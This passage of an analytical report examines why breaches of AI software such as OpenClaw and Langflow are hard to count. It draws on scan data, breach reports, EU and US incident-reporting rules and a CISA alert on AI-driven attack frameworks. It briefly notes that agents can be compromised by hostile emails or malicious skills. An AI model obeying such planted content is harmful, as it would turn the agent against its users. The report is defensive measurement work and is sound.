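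SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed copies to "prior breach activity", the closest of these figures to a count of victims. However, a link to an earlier breach doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. The breach could have happened before the owner installed the agent, which few people had heard of until late January. On a cloud service, the address might have belonged to another customer at the time.

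For an agent, exposure to the internet is only part of the danger. CyberDesserts points out that closing the port removes an agent from scan counts without changing what it can do. It can still read a hostile email or load a malicious skill, so an agent that no scan finds can still become a victim.

### Why stars and downloads don't help

Without a count of installations, people often use GitHub stars to show how popular a product is. In August, Reiter and colleagues cited Langflow's 153,000 stars as evidence of wide adoption. Stars are a reasonable sign of interest, but they don't measure installations. Anyone with an account can star a project without installing it, and a company can run fifty copies without starring it.

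A product's star count doesn't predict how many exposed servers it has per star. Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw had about 335,000 stars on 24 March, a week before the count of 63,070 exposed copies, or about one exposed copy for every five stars. Langflow had one for every 21 stars in June, even if all 7,000 servers in the Censys search still existed.

Download counts show how often people or programs fetched the software, which can differ greatly from how many machines run it. An automated build may download the same package hundreds of times a day, while a company may download it once and copy it to all its machines. People also stop using software without telling anyone. If Langflow had a million downloads and 500 compromised servers, the ratio of 0.05% would be a very poor measure of the risk to someone running a server.

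### What breach reports record

Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* is the best-known collection of real breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting software flaws, which were a more common way in than stolen credentials for the first time. The sample contains more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. According to the blog Hive Security, contributors included police forces, incident-response firms and national response teams.

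The 31% covers all kinds of software. Verizon's summary mentions AI as a tool that speeds up attacks and as an unapproved service that employees use, but gives no figure for breaches of AI software. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), by Tenable, which contributed data, doesn't give one either. Tenable sorted exploited flaws by product type and found that development tools had the largest share of unfixed systems. That group might include some AI software, but Tenable doesn't name any.

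Verizon's 31% figure includes every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. The headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) incorrectly attributes that 31% of breaches to AI-assisted attacks.

Even a separate category for AI software would have revealed little about the attacks of 2026. Hive Security reports that the data covers November 2024 to October 2025. OpenClaw's first version came out in November 2025, and VulnCheck had listed only one of the twelve exploited Langflow flaws by the end of October.

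Estimating AI breaches from the share of exploited flaws that are in AI products requires assuming that every exploited flaw causes the same number of breaches. If 31% of 22,000 breaches began with a flaw, that makes about 6,800. VulnCheck found that 5.7% of newly exploited flaws were in AI products, and applying that percentage to the 6,800 would suggest about 390 AI breaches. But a single flaw in a popular firewall might cause a thousand breaches, while a flaw in a little-known agent library might cause none.

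Verizon's sample contains breaches that somebody noticed and passed on to a contributor, so its percentages can change from year to year when contributors change or when one kind of breach becomes easier to detect. Hive Security is therefore too confident in arguing that these changes reflect real shifts and not quirks of the sample. Still, a sample this large and varied is much better evidence about victims than decoys are.

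Other sources see different groups of victims:

| Source | Who is included | Who is usually missing | Does it record the exploited product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-response firms | Organisations that call in investigators | Hobbyists, and companies that just delete the server | Often, but mostly in private files |
| Insurers | Policyholders who make a claim | The uninsured, and losses too small to claim | Sometimes, if an investigator found it |
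| Breach notices | Organisations that must disclose a loss of personal data | Victims of cryptocurrency mining, or of key theft that exposed no personal data | Rarely |
| Bills for model use | Customers who notice unexpected charges | Customers whose thieves use too little to stand out | No, unless someone traces the stolen key |

Incident-response firms have the best evidence on how attackers got in, but they choose which cases to publish. Microsoft's investigations of LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra usefully describe individual attacks, but three selected cases can't show how common such attacks are.

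Insurers know more about costs because they have to decide how much to pay. Their records could still omit the role of AI software. If ransomware spreads from a Langflow server to the rest of a company, the insurer will probably record the claim as ransomware. A victim billed $400 for stolen computing power will probably never file a claim.

Model providers may be in the best position to measure losses from stolen API keys. They can see when a key's use suddenly jumps, which keys they cancel for abuse and how much they refund. If the large providers published yearly totals, the figures would include theft through exploited flaws, malicious packages and carelessness. Attributing a loss to a particular product would also require finding out where the thief got the key, but most customers probably just replace the key.

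### Europe's reporting duty

Compulsory reporting could reduce these gaps because it doesn't depend on victims hiring an investigator or attracting a journalist. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The EU agency ENISA opened the reporting website on the same day, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026).

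After learning of the exploitation, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The notification goes to a national response team, which passes it to teams in other countries where the product is available. ENISA normally receives a copy at once, but in exceptional cases it gets only part of the information at first.

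These reports will improve lists of exploited flaws more than counts of victims. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a manufacturer submits one notification for each exploited vulnerability, so a flaw that attackers used on 5,000 servers would produce as many notifications as one they used on a single server. The form has fields for the CVE identifier, the kind of exploit, the attacker, and the severity and impact. A manufacturer could perhaps enter the number of victims under impact, but it often won't know that number because its customers run the software on their own machines.

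Much AI software will also be missing from the reports at first. Manufacturers don't have to report exploitation that they already knew about before 11 September, which probably excludes the twelve Langflow flaws on VulnCheck's August list. Organisations that support open-source software without selling it, which the law calls stewards, don't have to report until 11 December 2027. Li and colleagues note that OpenClaw's developers announced a foundation to look after the project. If the law treats that foundation as a steward, it won't have to report even serious attacks before that date.

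ENISA doesn't appear to have published any totals by early December 2026. It must prepare a report on trends every two years, and the first is due by September 2028. According to the law's text, reproduced by Springlex (2024), that report goes to a group of national authorities, so the public may get less detail. ENISA will add fixed vulnerabilities to its public database, which should help researchers who count exploited flaws.

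### The pending US rule

The US plans to collect reports from victims under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which would give covered organisations 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. But Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule that puts the law into effect, and sent the rule to the White House for review a year later. It was still pending on 10 November 2026, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

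CISA introduced a more detailed form on 9 November. It records whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and classifies the attacker's behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods. This should help CISA recognise when several incidents belong to one campaign. However, ATT&CK categories don't identify the product attacked. An attack on an exposed Langflow server and one on an exposed firewall could both go under "exploit public-facing application", so researchers would also need the product's name or a CVE identifier.

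Even a complete US reporting system would miss many victims of attacks on AI software. A small design company with a hijacked Langflow server probably isn't critical infrastructure, and a stolen key that runs up a $2,000 bill may not be serious enough to report. CISA can also protect voluntary reports from disclosure, which encourages companies to report incidents but leaves outsiders dependent on whatever totals the agency releases.

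If both systems work as planned, Europe will collect reports of exploited products and the US will collect reports of affected organisations. Matching the reports by CVE identifier could connect flaws with victims, provided both governments record the identifier and share the data.

### CISA's "numerous incidents"

An official statement can reveal little about scale. For example, CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) warned about AI-driven attack programs such as Artex and Cairn. CISA said it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations in the US.

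The CISA alert is stronger evidence than a report of attacks on decoys, because CISA responded to incidents at real organisations. But it gives the number of incidents only as "numerous", and it omits the starting date, the number of successful break-ins, the products involved and the losses. Readers therefore can't tell whether the problem is growing or compare it with ordinary attacks.

The incidents also don't belong in a count of attacks on AI software. The alert is about AI as the attacker, and the targets could have been firewalls, websites or email servers. AI is sometimes both the attacker and the target, as in the attack on MONAI Label, but it's unclear from the alert whether this was true of any of CISA's own cases.

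CISA adds that these programs let attackers work faster and target more organisations, but don't change which vulnerabilities attackers target. The zero-day in MONAI Label is an exception. CISA may be right about most incidents, but a breakdown by vulnerability would let readers check.

CISA has good reasons to leave out some details. Victims may want to stay anonymous, investigations may still be running, and a defender can follow the alert's advice without knowing the number of incidents. The agency could still publish a monthly total of confirmed break-ins.

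### What an incident report would need

An incident report could support estimates of prevalence and harm if it included these fields:

| Field | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| Product, version and relevant settings | To identify affected AI software and compare it with similar systems |
| Number of systems the organisation runs, and how many are reachable from the internet | To calculate the share compromised |
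| Way in, with a CVE identifier if there is one and a level of confidence | To separate exploited flaws from guessed passwords and stolen keys |
| Result: failed attempt, break-in or confirmed theft | To avoid counting attempts as victims |
| Dates of the first break-in, its discovery and the end of access | To assign the incident to the right period and measure delays |
| Loss, divided into model charges, repairs, lost business and harm to others, minus refunds | To add up costs without counting any twice |
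| A shared incident number | To connect a key stolen from one company with charges at another |
| What the owner checked, even if they found nothing | To tell a clean system from one that nobody examined |

Measuring prevalence requires reports from organisations that found no break-in as well as from victims. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen organisations running Langflow check their servers at the end of a year. Forty-five find that attackers got in through a Langflow flaw, at a total cost of $900,000, and the other 955 find no such break-in. The measured prevalence is 4.5%, the average loss per victim is $20,000 and the average loss across all 1,000 organisations is $900. If only the 45 victims had reported, researchers would know the total loss and the average loss per victim, but not the share of organisations that attackers had broken into.
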